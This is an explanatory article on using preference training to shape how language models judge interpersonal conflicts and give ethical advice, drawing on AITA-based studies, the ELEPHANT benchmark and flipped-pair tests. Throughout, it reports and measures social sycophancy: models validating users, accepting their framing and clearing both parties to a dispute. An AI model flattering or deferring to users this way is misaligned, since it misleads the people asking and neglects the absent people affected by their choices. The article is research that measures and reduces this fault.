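# Training language models to give sound ethical advice with rounds of human feedback

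## How a model learns to judge and advise

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People sometimes ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether they have treated somebody badly. The answer usually contains a judgement and some reasons. Developers can shape both through preference training, a late stage of training in which people or other models compare two answers to the same question. The model is then trained to make answers like the preferred one more likely.

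In an invented case, a man's sister borrowed money from him and has stopped talking about paying it back. While she was out of the room, he read the messages on her phone. He asks a chatbot whether he was wrong.

One answer clears him because he had a real stake in where the money went, she had dodged his questions, and he looked only once. It advises him to tell her what he knows and agree on a repayment date. Another answer faults him because the loan gave him a claim on the money but not on her private conversations, and he could have pressed her directly. It advises him to apologize before he brings up the debt. Both answers are fluent, polite and practical, but they differ in the verdict (whether he acted wrongly overall) and the justification (the reasons for the verdict).

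The request is ethically sensitive because the sister has a stake in the answer but isn't part of the conversation. Her brother may confront her if the answer clears him, or apologise and let the debt slide if it faults him. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models side with users partly because their training optimises strongly for the user and leaves out the people affected by what the user does next. This behaviour is usually called social sycophancy, which means affirming users' actions, views or self-image more than the case deserves.

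The model also has only what the brother typed. He may have left out that she had twice told him to stay off her phone. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) points out that language models judge a dilemma as the user presents it and cannot examine the missing context. A chatbot can ask him a follow-up question, but the answer still comes from his side. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, treats overconfidence about one-sided accounts as a fault in itself. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives the example of a model agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after reading one person's account.

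Ethical advice also has no answer key, so nobody can check it the way they would check a sum or a date. More facts about the phone and the loan would help answer the brother's question, but two people who knew all the facts could still disagree about how much privacy a sister in debt can expect from her family.

### How many people ask

The largest recent figure is that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, and nearly half of those concern conflicts with other people. It comes from an unpublished OpenAI document that an employee gave to The New York Times, as reported in Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many different users ask for such advice. Infobae also reports that OpenAI's model-behaviour team had found that ChatGPT gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner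 will fall in love again, and tended to start analysing before it had enough context.

Anthropic researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. They then used a classifier to find conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. About 38,000, or 6%, qualified. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26% and relationships 12%.

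Relationship guidance works out to about 0.7% of the Claude conversations, and interpersonal conflict to around 7% of ChatGPT's. Different definitions probably explain much of this tenfold gap. Anthropic excluded requests for general information or opinion and filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, so a quarrel with a manager may well have counted as career advice. OpenAI has not made public how it drew its categories. Researchers' earlier estimate for ChatGPT, reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2025), was lower, at 1.9% for relationship advice and talk about personal feelings.

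Surveys, which count people, give steadier estimates. A May 2026 poll for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adult internet users had used a language model in the past six months for at least one personal or social purpose, including entertainment. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, which is roughly one in seven adult internet users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support, which overlaps with asking for advice but isn't the same. Younger people seem to ask more. In a 2025 survey by the dating company Match Group and the Kinsey Institute, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, nearly half of the adults under 30 reported having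 used AI for relationship advice.

### From predicting text to comparing answers

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust it to better predict the next piece of text. The text includes advice columns, novels, legal guides and many online arguments about phones and money. A model fresh from pretraining could continue the brother's message with sympathy, an insult, or another man's story about his own sister. It has learned enough to produce either of the answers above, but it doesn't reliably give either one, or answer at all.

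In supervised finetuning (SFT), developers collect example answers written by people or a stronger model and train the model to reproduce them. After SFT, the model replies to the brother directly with advice. It may still not have learned which of the two answers is better, because it learned by imitation.

SFT trains the model to predict each word of an example answer. In an answer of two hundred words, the verdict may depend on only one or two of them ("you were wrong", "you weren't wrong"), and nearly all of the training signal goes to the rest. The model also has no other answer to compare the example with. If the example faults the brother, nothing in it marks that judgment as more important than the kind opening or the tidy next steps. When one writer clears people like the brother and another faults them, the model learns to do each some of the time. A large set of examples that all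 follow one norm would change the model's verdicts, but somebody has to write that set, and even then the model never sees a near miss, an answer that sounds just as good but gets the case wrong.

Comparisons show the model near misses alongside better answers. The basic unit is the preference pair, two answers to the same question with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the brother example, the second answer is marked as better. The two answers are about equally fluent and long, so the remaining difference is the one the rater cared about. Raters do not need to be able to write good advice, only to recognise the better of two attempts. Some methods first train a separate reward model to predict raters' choices, and others train on the pairs directly. Both shift the language model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one.

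Comparing two answers can teach a model only how they differ. If the finetuned model always says the brother did nothing wrong, choosing between two of its answers may improve the wording but will never teach it to fault him. Language models tend to side with the user by default, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added answers that the model wrote from the viewpoint of other people in the conflict, which in the brother's case would include his sister.

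In this kind of training, the rater is often another model. In the training Anthropic describes, Claude produced two answers to each invented relationship scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a frozen copy of the model being trained to predict who else the advice would affect and whether each person would accept or veto an answer. No human compared answers in either case, so "human feedback" is the wrong term for both.

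One round of training is often not enough. Training changes the answers the model gives the brother, so the old pairs compare answers it no longer produces. Developers therefore work in rounds, each time sampling answers from the current model, collecting feedback on them and training again. Training can also introduce new faults. Afterwards, some of the models that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked with occasionally replied as one of the people in the conflict and described their own hurt feelings, as if the chatbot were the sister. Another round of training, on new pairs that favoured answers in an assistant's voice, fixed this.

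### Verdict, justification, tone and stance

Advice can improve in at least four ways, which are its verdict, its reasons, its tone and its willingness to take a stance. A model can improve on one of these while the others stay the same or get worse. Two answers might both tell the brother he was wrong, one because his sister could find out and refuse to repay him, and the other because the messages belonged to her and to the people who wrote to her. Answers that give the second reason can still differ in tone, as "You were worried, and it still wasn't yours to read" does from "You snooped." An answer can also avoid taking a stance. If it tells him that families handle privacy differently, and that what counts is how the two of them talk about it now, it may be warm and sensible, but it doesn't answer his question.

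To study a model's verdicts and explanations independently, researchers have to collect them separately. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models return a verdict and a one-paragraph explanation as separate items. They then scored how sure each explanation sounded by counting words such as "clearly" and "obviously", subtracting the count of words such as "seems" and "perhaps", and dividing by the explanation's length. This score measures wording and cannot show whether the reasons support the verdict. They also caution that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation that played no part in producing the verdict. A model that learns to give a particular verdict has therefore not necessarily learned the reasons for it.

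Stance is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a common measure leaves out neutral answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report the action endorsement rate, which is the share of answers that endorse what the user did, counting only answers that explicitly endorse or criticise it. Suppose that out of a hundred answers to the brother, 30 endorse what he did, 20 criticise it and 50 do neither. The rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. If training turns 20 of the endorsements into neutral answers, the rate drops to 10 out of 30, about 33%, even though no more answers tell him he was wrong. That might be an improvement, given how little the model knows about the sister, but most readers would take the lower rate to mean that more answers criticised him.

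The format of the question also affects whether a model takes a stance. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models a list of labels, the models nearly always chose one. They gave answers without a clear verdict mainly when they saw the dilemma with no instructions. A test that forces a choice may therefore understate how often a model would avoid a clear verdict in ordinary use.

A model's tone can change without changing its verdicts, but in training the two tend to change together. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimising models for warm and friendly answers made them more sycophantic as a side effect. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training for helpfulness and empathy, combined with the fact that it hears only one side of a story, makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when a user pushes back.

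### AITA posts

For verdicts to compare a model against, many researchers go to a Reddit forum called r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA. People post an account of a conflict and ask whether they were at fault, and readers reply with a short label and usually some reasons. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva translate the forum's five labels into plainer categories of fault, which fit the brother's case like this:

| Forum label | Who is at fault | A reader's view of the brother's case |
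|---|---|---|
| YTA ("You're the Asshole") | The poster | He had no business reading her messages |
| NTA ("Not the Asshole") | The other party, not the poster | She took his money and avoided him, so he had cause to look |
| ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") | Both | He snooped and she dodged the debt |
| NAH ("No Assholes Here") | Neither | He was worried, she was ashamed |
| INFO ("More information needed") | Cannot tell yet | Had she ever let him use her phone? |

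Studies use the labels differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025 and used all five categories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave each post the verdict of its top-rated reply and kept only two outcomes, at fault or not. A post that divided readers evenly therefore gets as firm a label as one on which everyone agreed, and there is no label for the view that both parties behaved badly. In both studies, the label records what readers concluded from one party's account. It covers the verdict and, through INFO, the option of withholding one, but does not grade justification or tone.

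Even the verdict in an answer can be hard to identify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people judge which of the five categories each of 100 free-form model answers fitted, using a sample that deliberately overrepresented ambiguous answers. Agreement was 66.1%, or 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The disagreements were mainly between "both at fault" and "poster at fault", and between "neither" and "not enough information". On whether the answer faulted the poster at all, agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76. So if a model tells the brother that he crossed a line and that his sister has some explaining to do, two careful readers will probably agree that it faulted him but may well disagree about whether it faulted her.

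## Deciding which norms the advice should meet

Before raters can compare answers, somebody has to decide what makes one better than another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) includes a hard case from Reddit. A parent of two has been asked to help pay for a brother's graduate school and can afford to, but wants to know if it is okay not to. One sample judgement printed with the case clears the parent on the grounds that they owe more to their children, and another faults the parent on the grounds that family comes first.

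Developers could base the target on the majority verdict of a crowd, the full spread of people's verdicts, an ethical theory, a written set of principles, or what everyone affected could accept. These options don't all lead to the same answer for the parent, and some don't produce a verdict.

### The majority verdict

Suppose 60 out of 100 readers fault the parent. The simplest target is the majority's label, under which any answer that faults the parent is preferred. AITA has thousands of such labels, and developers who use them don't have to impose their own view. But using them discards the judgments of the other 40 readers, who may have had the better argument.

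The best-known attempt to learn moral judgement from a crowd is Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). It rates "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. On unseen examples from the same collection, its judgements matched the crowd's 92.8% of the time. Delphi was trained by supervised learning, without preference pairs, but choosing the labels raises the same problem in both kinds of training.

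Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, object that a model like this can at best mimic the people who supplied its labels. They accept that people's collected judgements may be useful for describing what those people think. But a system that answers "it's wrong" is making a claim about what ought to happen, which goes beyond description. They contrast this with a famous contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. The parent's question has no measurable answer like the ox's weight, so the fact that a verdict is the average gives no particular reason to think it is right.

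Majorities can also be badly wrong. Talat and colleagues point to prejudice against Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe and which a model could learn from labels collected there. Societies have dropped views like this partly because dissenters argued with the majority, but dissenters have nobody to argue with when the view comes from a trained model. No particular person is accountable for the model's judgements, whereas a crowdworker can, in principle, be accountable for their own.

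Some problems would remain even with a more representative crowd. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems of any complexity, that different ways of combining their judgements give different results, and that the combined judgements may be inconsistent. In the parent's case, for example, three readers might all think that refusing is wrong only if siblings owe each other this kind of help and the parent can pay without harming the children.

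| | Do siblings owe this help? | Can the parent pay without harming the children? | Is refusing wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reader B | Yes | No | No |
| Reader C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each reader's judgments are consistent, the majority's judgments contradict each other. A model trained on the majority's reasons and verdict would tell the parent that the help is owed and affordable, but that refusing is fine.

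Delphi's developers, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), answer this kind of criticism in a later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They write that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgements, not to prescribe a moral truth. They released the judgements without necessarily endorsing them, and they acknowledge that the people who made them were mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They do not think Delphi is ready to be an authoritative guide to anyone's daily decisions.

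They also defend starting from examples. General rules conflict in ordinary life, as when somebody lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and whoever picks the rules builds in their own values. Using many people's judgements of simple cases leaves researchers less room to do that. But they agree that a crowd's prejudices need correcting, and they adopt the philosopher John Rawls's idea that ethics has to "work from both ends", using principles and common judgements to correct each other.

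This is a good defence of a research tool that forecasts opinion, but not of a chatbot that gives advice. The parent asked whether refusing is okay and will read a forecast of readers' opinions as the answer. A developer could have the chatbot say that most readers would find fault. That describes opinion and might be useful to know, but the developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should recommend.

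### The spread of verdicts

Russo and colleagues use the full split of readers' verdicts as their target. If 60 of 100 readers fault the parent, the target is 60/40 rather than the single label "wrong". They started with AITA posts from the second half of 2024 and kept only replies that said whether the poster was at fault, which made up 98.6% of comments. Models tend to favour the narrator and may have memorised Reddit threads, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's phrasing. They then dropped any retelling that the same model still identified as AITA material, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements.

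For each dilemma, they asked a model for as many judgements as there were human ones and compared how often people and the model judged the behaviour acceptable. If 40% of people judged the parent's behaviour acceptable and the model did so 90% of the time, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Across all dilemmas, the average gap was 25 points for the best individual models, which came from OpenAI, and 22 for a "council" that pooled the verdicts of ten models. Agreement was good where at least 90% of people gave the same verdict. Where people split almost evenly, the gap was about 30 points for the council and 34 for the OpenAI models, and even the best models often gave one dominant verdict. The OpenAI models included o1 and o3-mini, which are well behind the models people use now, so the gap may have changed.

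The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 kinds. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models mostly favored the same values as people but concentrated on them much more heavily. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, against 5.5% of people's. Child welfare, which may well decide the parent's case, was among the values that models underused.

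To narrow the gap, the researchers counted which values people raise for each topic and drew small random profiles from those counts, such as three values with weights that add up to one. The model then judged the dilemma once for each profile. One profile might stress care and responsibility, and the next child welfare and freedom. A profile doesn't contain the verdict, so a model could in principle keep its old verdict and change only the values it cites to justify it.

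Dynamic Moral Profiling reduced the average gap from the council's 22 points to 8, which Russo and colleagues report as a 64.3% improvement in alignment. The gap fell from 31 points to 5 in the dilemmas that divided people most, and from 24 to 11 on 300 further AITA dilemmas that weren't used to build the list of values. The method works only through the prompt and doesn't retrain the model, so the model would presumably go back to its old verdicts without the profiles.

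The 5-point figure is less impressive than it looks, because random verdicts would also do very well on dilemmas that split people evenly. The drop in the overall average is better evidence, since random verdicts would have made the match worse wherever people agreed.

Matching the spread of people's judgments has a drawback as a target for advice, though, because each parent gets only one answer. A model that matched the crowd perfectly would fault 60 of 100 parents in this position and clear the other 40, and none of them would learn that people disagree. Russo and colleagues therefore also tested a version that merges several value profiles into a single answer. In a study with 100 participants, people rated the merged answers as clearly more pluralistic than ordinary ones but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons. Showing disagreement within one answer seems feasible, but developers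 shouldn't expect raters to reward it much unless they ask raters to look for it.

### A theory or a set of principles

An ethical theory offers one way of reasoning for every case. Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, the parent should compare what the money would do for the brother with what it would do for the children. This also raises the awkward question of whether a stranger needs the money more than any of them. Under a duty-based (deontological) theory, it matters whether the parent promised anything and whether duties to children come before duties to siblings, and the parent is probably blameless. Under virtue ethics, the question is what a generous and prudent person would do, and the two sides could still disagree about that.

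Models can learn something about an ethical theory from few examples. Jiang and colleagues finetuned Delphi on 100 examples for each task in ETHICS, a benchmark with separate tasks for utilitarianism, deontology, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. Delphi's accuracy was 2.5% to 100.9% higher, in relative terms, than that of the comparison models. Choosing which theory to teach is harder. Snoswell and colleagues write that there are many good theories and no definitive way to choose among them. A parent who rejects utilitarianism also has little reason to care that an answer follows from it.

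A written set of principles, such as Anthropic's for Claude, can draw on several theories as well as on ordinary practice. In the parent's case, one principle might be "Don't fault people for declining to give what they never promised, but point out what refusing may do to the relationship."

The main argument for writing principles down is that other people can read them and object. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi's moral philosophy, mentions earlier criticism of training that aims to make models ethical but doesn't state its values, and so mixes conflicting views. The paper therefore supports stating the values explicitly. Talat and colleagues likewise hold that debate requires transparency about the norms.

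Somebody still has to write the document, which gives them the concentrated influence that Delphi's developers wanted to avoid. A developer can consult the public on the wording, but a principle with broad support can still be hard to apply. "Be generous to family" and "Put your children first" would both get many votes, but they conflict here until somebody ranks them or says when each one applies.

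Jiang and colleagues tried combining rules with examples. They wrote ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain", into a program. The program combines verdicts based on these rules with Delphi's own verdicts on the situation, its parts and its paraphrases. It marks contradictions among the verdicts and searches for the final judgement that fits best overall. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on strongly charged questions designed to make Delphi err and lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones. The rules seem to help most with absurd cases, such as genocide that creates jobs. The result doesn't suggest that they would settle the parent's case, where no rule as plain as "do not kill" applies.

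### What everyone affected could accept

Another approach is to aim for advice that everyone who will live with the result could accept. Here those people are the brother, the two children and perhaps a partner. Snoswell and colleagues touch on the underlying idea when they cite the philosopher T. M. Scanlon for the view that people who disagree show each other respect by justifying themselves to one another. The advice then has to take account of the brother, which it wouldn't have to do if the model were guided only by the parent's views, and his interests count whether or not most strangers would side with him.

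In the parent's case, this target probably favours a compromise, such as offering the brother a smaller sum or a loan, leaving the children's savings alone, and explaining the limit to him honestly. That may be the most useful advice, but it doesn't answer the parent's question, because people who agree on a loan can still disagree about whether refusing outright would have been wrong.

The target also depends on what counts as acceptance. If the brother would reject anything short of full fees and his rejection counts, the most stubborn person decides. If only reasonable rejections count, somebody has to decide which ones are reasonable, which again requires written principles. In training, a model usually has to predict how each person would react, as it did for the stakeholder veto that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used. Here it would have to do so from the parent's account alone.

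### Warmth without deference

A norm for verdicts doesn't settle how the model should deliver them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that penalising warm answers to reduce social sycophancy would be a mistake. The paper distinguishes deference, where the user's view changes the model's judgement, from conversational receptiveness, a social psychology term for language that shows willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. A receptive answer could tell the parent that it is understandable to worry about protecting the children's money, but that refusing all help is still wrong.

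The researchers took AITA posts on which the top-rated comment faulted the poster, and scored the human comments along with answers in which four models also faulted the poster. Each response could get up to four points for social sycophancy, based on whether it validated the poster, was indirect, accepted the poster's framing and sounded positive. A language model rated receptiveness. The two scores tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.64, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrite the human comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but their sycophancy scores rose substantially. So a test of this kind can penalise an answer for how it is phrased, even when it tells the user they were wrong.

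In a preregistered experiment, with the plan fixed in advance, Isley and colleagues tested whether people value that manner. They recruited 200 people online and showed each of them five posts, each with two replies, an original that faulted the poster and a more receptive rewrite with the same conclusion. Half of the 100 originals in the pool came from people and half from models. On a seven-point quality scale, participants rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals and the rewrites of model answers 0.13 points higher. They also expected posters to be more likely to listen to the rewrites. Participants who themselves thought the poster was in the wrong showed the same overall pattern, so sympathy with the poster doesn't explain it.

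The relevant figure for chatbots is small, at 0.13. Model answers were already much more receptive than Reddit comments, so they had less to gain. The experiment recorded what people said they preferred, but did not test whether a receptive answer leads anyone to apologise or change their mind.

To measure deference, the researchers gave models each conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral third-person account. A case scores 1 if the model's verdict is harsher in the third-person version, 0 if it is milder and 0.5 if it is the same. Suppose the verdict is the same in 80 of 100 cases, harsher in the third person in 16 and milder in 4. The average is (80 × 0.5 + 16) / 100, or 0.56, which indicates some deference to the person asking. An average of 0.5 means no overall tilt, although individual verdicts may have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out.

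When Claude Sonnet 5 was told to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. The same instruction raised the score of Gemini 3.7 Flash, a Google model, from 0.49 to 0.54. The instruction had changed the verdicts. When the models wrote their answer first and then rephrased it without changing the judgement, they scored 0.48 and 0.50, and receptiveness still rose considerably. Isley and colleagues used only prompts, with no retraining, so it remains open whether preference training can also change manner without changing verdicts. Their results suggest that a target should have separate grades for verdict and manner. Otherwise a rater who likes a kind answer to the parent may unintentionally reward a lenient verdict.

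### What the written target must specify

A written target looks like the most practical of these options, mainly because it can use the others as evidence. The spread of human verdicts can help identify contested cases, and checking who is affected can reveal interests the user didn't mention. But if the target is only to be fair, honest and kind, raters would have to settle the parent's case by instinct. The document needs instructions for at least three kinds of case.

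**Cases with a clear verdict.** The document should list kinds of conduct that an answer must fault or must not fault, with examples. If nearly everyone agrees about a case, that is a reason to list it, but the writers also have to check the verdict against their principles, because majorities have held mistaken moral views. One popular comment is much weaker evidence. Even where Reddit's top comment and a model's answer both faulted the poster, participants in the receptiveness experiment disagreed 27% of the time. Sometimes it will be easier to rule verdicts out than to require one. Snoswell and colleagues suggest judging a model as people judge one another, by whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, its reasons are adequate, it treats similar cases alike and its mistakes are reasonable. Of the 69 evaluation papers they surveyed, 52 compared models' judgements with a reference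 answer, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable.

**Cases where disagreement should show.** The document has to specify what an answer should look like in these cases, because a model could satisfy "reflect disagreement" by giving different users opposite verdicts or by never taking a position. For the parent, it could require the answer to state that people differ over what siblings owe each other, give the best reason on each side, and name the consideration that would decide between them. It should also specify whether the model may then favor one side. If so, the model should favor the same side for any two parents with the same facts.

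**When to ask for more facts.** Only 3 of the 69 papers tested whether a model can recognize when it needs more information. Training labels can also leave out this case. Russo and colleagues kept only the two verdict labels, so a model trained on their data would never see "not enough information" as a correct response. A workable rule is to ask when a plausible reply would change the verdict. The parent's income probably wouldn't, since the post already says that the money is there. An earlier promise to the brother might, and so might learning that paying would empty the children's college fund. The document should also limit the number of questions, or the model could keep asking and never answer. After one or two questions, it could give a conditional verdict, such as "If you promised him this money, backing out now would be wrong. If you didn't, you can say no, but tell him soon enough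 to find another way to pay."

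## Measuring the finetuned model before preference training

Testing only the finished chatbot can't show whether preference training caused a fault or reduced it. Suppose a developer tests a finished chatbot on 100 people who were in the wrong, and it tells 80 of them that they weren't. The developer might suspect preference training, because people often like answers that take their side. If the model made this mistake with only 50 of them at the end of SFT, preference training made the fault worse. If it already made the mistake with 90, preference training reduced the fault, and dropping it would make the chatbot worse.

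Developers can also credit gains to the wrong stage. A developer might announce that preference training produced a model that matches readers' verdicts 75% of the time, when SFT had already brought it to 74%. To measure what preference training added, the developer has to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model) at the end of SFT and give it the same questions as every later checkpoint, with the same instructions and judge.

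### Why accuracy is not enough

The most obvious measurement is how often the model's verdict matches the readers' verdict. Take 100 AITA posts, and suppose readers found 70 of the posters not at fault and 30 at fault. A model that never finds fault with anyone scores 70%. It is also useless to the 30 people who most needed to hear something else. A second model can reach the same accuracy in a completely different way:

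| | Never finds fault | Sometimes finds fault |
|---|---|---|
| Posters at fault whom it faults | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Posters not at fault whom it clears | 70 of 70 | 50 of 70 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The second model faults 20 people who, by the readers' norm, did nothing wrong. Training a model not to side with the user can easily make this over-criticalness worse, so a baseline should report both kinds of error separately.

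Balancing the test set also helps, because a model that clears everyone then scores only 50%. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) used 2,000 posts on which the top comment faulted the poster and 2,000 on which it didn't. The eight models tested cleared 42% of the at-fault posters on average, with a range of 18% to 65%.

### The ELEPHANT measures

That paper was the first version of ELEPHANT, now a common benchmark for social sycophancy. In the final version, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, build on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. An answer can protect a user's face by affirming them or by avoiding anything that might challenge them. The benchmark has four measures, shown here with the man who read his sister's messages:

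| Measure | What counts | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The answer affirms the user's feelings or perspective | "Of course you felt you had to look" |
| Indirectness | The answer hedges or makes vague suggestions where it could give clear guidance | "It might be worth reflecting on how you both communicate" |
| Framing acceptance | The answer stays within the user's account without questioning its assumptions | Tips for recovering money from a sister who is "dodging" him |
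| Moral sycophancy | The model clears whichever party is asking | It clears him, and clears her when she asks |

An AI judge (GPT-4o) labels each answer yes or no for validation, indirectness and framing. Three annotators checked the judge on 450 examples, and it matched their majority label at least 83% of the time on each measure. The score is the model's rate minus the rate in answers people wrote to the same questions. If 72% of the model's answers validate the user and 22% of people's answers do, the score is 0.50. A score of 0 means the model does it as often as people do, which isn't necessarily the right amount. Cheng and colleagues note that validation can comfort people and that indirectness is polite in some cultures. Isley and colleagues found that kind wording alone can also raise this type of score.

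Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models between March and September 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all 11. In answers to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, the models validated the user 72% of the time (compared with 22% for people), were indirect 84% of the time (21% for people) and accepted the user's framing 88% of the time (60% for people). On 2,000 AITA posts where the consensus faulted the poster, the three rates were on average 46 percentage points higher for the models than for people. When given 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models did not challenge the assumption 86% of the time.

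Gemini was the exception: it validated at-fault posters about as often as people did and accepted their framing 21 points less often. GPT-5, which OpenAI had presented as less sycophantic, had the highest framing score on the bare statements. Model size made no consistent difference.

All 11 were finished models. The results show what users get at the end of training, but they can't show which stage produced it.

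### Telling the story from both sides

When a model clears a poster whom Reddit readers blamed, it may be favoring the user or applying a different norm from Reddit's. The flipped-pair test separates these explanations. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts where readers had cleared the poster and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's perspective. The model being tested then judges both versions, answering only "YTA" or "NTA". It shouldn't clear both people, whatever norms it applies, because each version blames the other party for the same events.

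In one pair, a daughter asks if she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the flipped version, the mother asks if she was wrong to say it. Gemini cleared the daughter and faulted the mother, while GPT-4o cleared both. On average, the 11 models cleared both parties in 48% of pairs. Claude and Gemini had the lowest rate at 15%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta had the highest at 68%. When the models could answer freely, they accepted both parties' framing in 76% of pairs.

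*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats clearing both parties to a dispute as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, since it requires inconsistent moral judgements. One weakness of the test is that it counts only pairs in which the model clears both parties, so a model that always faults both parties, or never gives a usable verdict, gets a perfect score of zero. The share of pairs in which the model faults both parties and the share without a usable verdict should therefore appear next to the main figure.

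The other weakness is that the retellings can be unfaithful. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project by Wang, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. If the mother's version leaves out the insult, clearing her may be reasonable. When Wang kept only the faithful retellings, measured sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. Anyone who uses flipped pairs as a baseline should probably read a sample of them first.

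### Attempts to lower the scores

Cheng and colleagues first tried prompts. Telling a model to be less validating or less indirect removed the behaviour everywhere, even where people would have comforted the user. They then added "when it is appropriate to do so", but models tended to apply the instruction to nearly every question or to almost none. Rewriting the user's question in the third person worked better on tone, lowering GPT-4o's validation score on at-fault posts from 0.76 to 0.32. But its framing score rose slightly, and it still cleared both parties in 35% of flipped pairs, down from 40%.

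They also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, a form of preference training that works directly on pairs of answers. Each pair had one model answer that validated the user and one that didn't. They marked whichever matched the human answer in this respect as chosen and the other as rejected, so that the model would learn to validate users when people would. They built pairs for indirectness and framing in the same way and tested the results on held-out data.

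On at-fault posts, training on validation pairs lowered the validation score from 0.58 to about zero, and training on indirectness pairs lowered the indirectness score from 0.75 to 0.11. Training on framing pairs didn't help with framing, perhaps because questioning an assumption takes more than a change of wording. The model trained to be more direct cleared both parties in 75% of flipped pairs, up from 68% before training. Some of the other trained versions scored zero on flipped pairs, but they had stopped giving a usable verdict on most prompts.

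So a model can become blunter and less comforting and still side with whoever is speaking. The researchers did better on this problem when they trained on dilemmas labelled by the value at stake. The best of these models, trained to favour responsibility, cleared both parties in 23% of pairs, although this training covered only yes-or-no answers.

### What finetuning on verdicts achieves

If the SFT examples contain people's verdicts, SFT alone should bring a model closer to those verdicts. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, using three small models that are now well out of date. Their data came from two parts of an older collection called Scruples. Anecdotes has about 32,000 AITA posts with readers' votes, which the researchers reduced to right or wrong. Dilemmas has 10,000 pairs of actions from which crowdworkers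 picked the less ethical one. One pair was posting amateur work on a piano forum and being mad at a boyfriend for not trusting you about where you are. Most annotators (80%) picked being mad at the boyfriend. Before finetuning, the Mistral model gave the piano post a 95% probability of being the less ethical action.

The researchers compared the probability that a model gave each answer with the share of people who chose it. They used two scores, and lower is better on both. Cross-entropy penalises a model for giving low probability to answers that people chose. Suppose 60% of readers say a poster was wrong. A model that puts 60% on "wrong" scores −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or 0.673, the best possible score for that post. A model that puts 90% on "wrong" scores 0.984, even though it agrees with the majority. A model that answers 50/50 to everything always scores 0.693.

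| Cross-entropy | Anecdotes, before → after | Dilemmas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.697 → 0.650 | 0.732 → 0.699 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.670 → 0.665 | 0.709 → 0.700 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.853 → 0.601 | 0.743 → 0.684 |

Finetuning improved all three models. On Dilemmas, they all started out worse than the 50/50 benchmark, and only Llama beat it after finetuning. The results on Anecdotes were more encouraging, especially for Llama.

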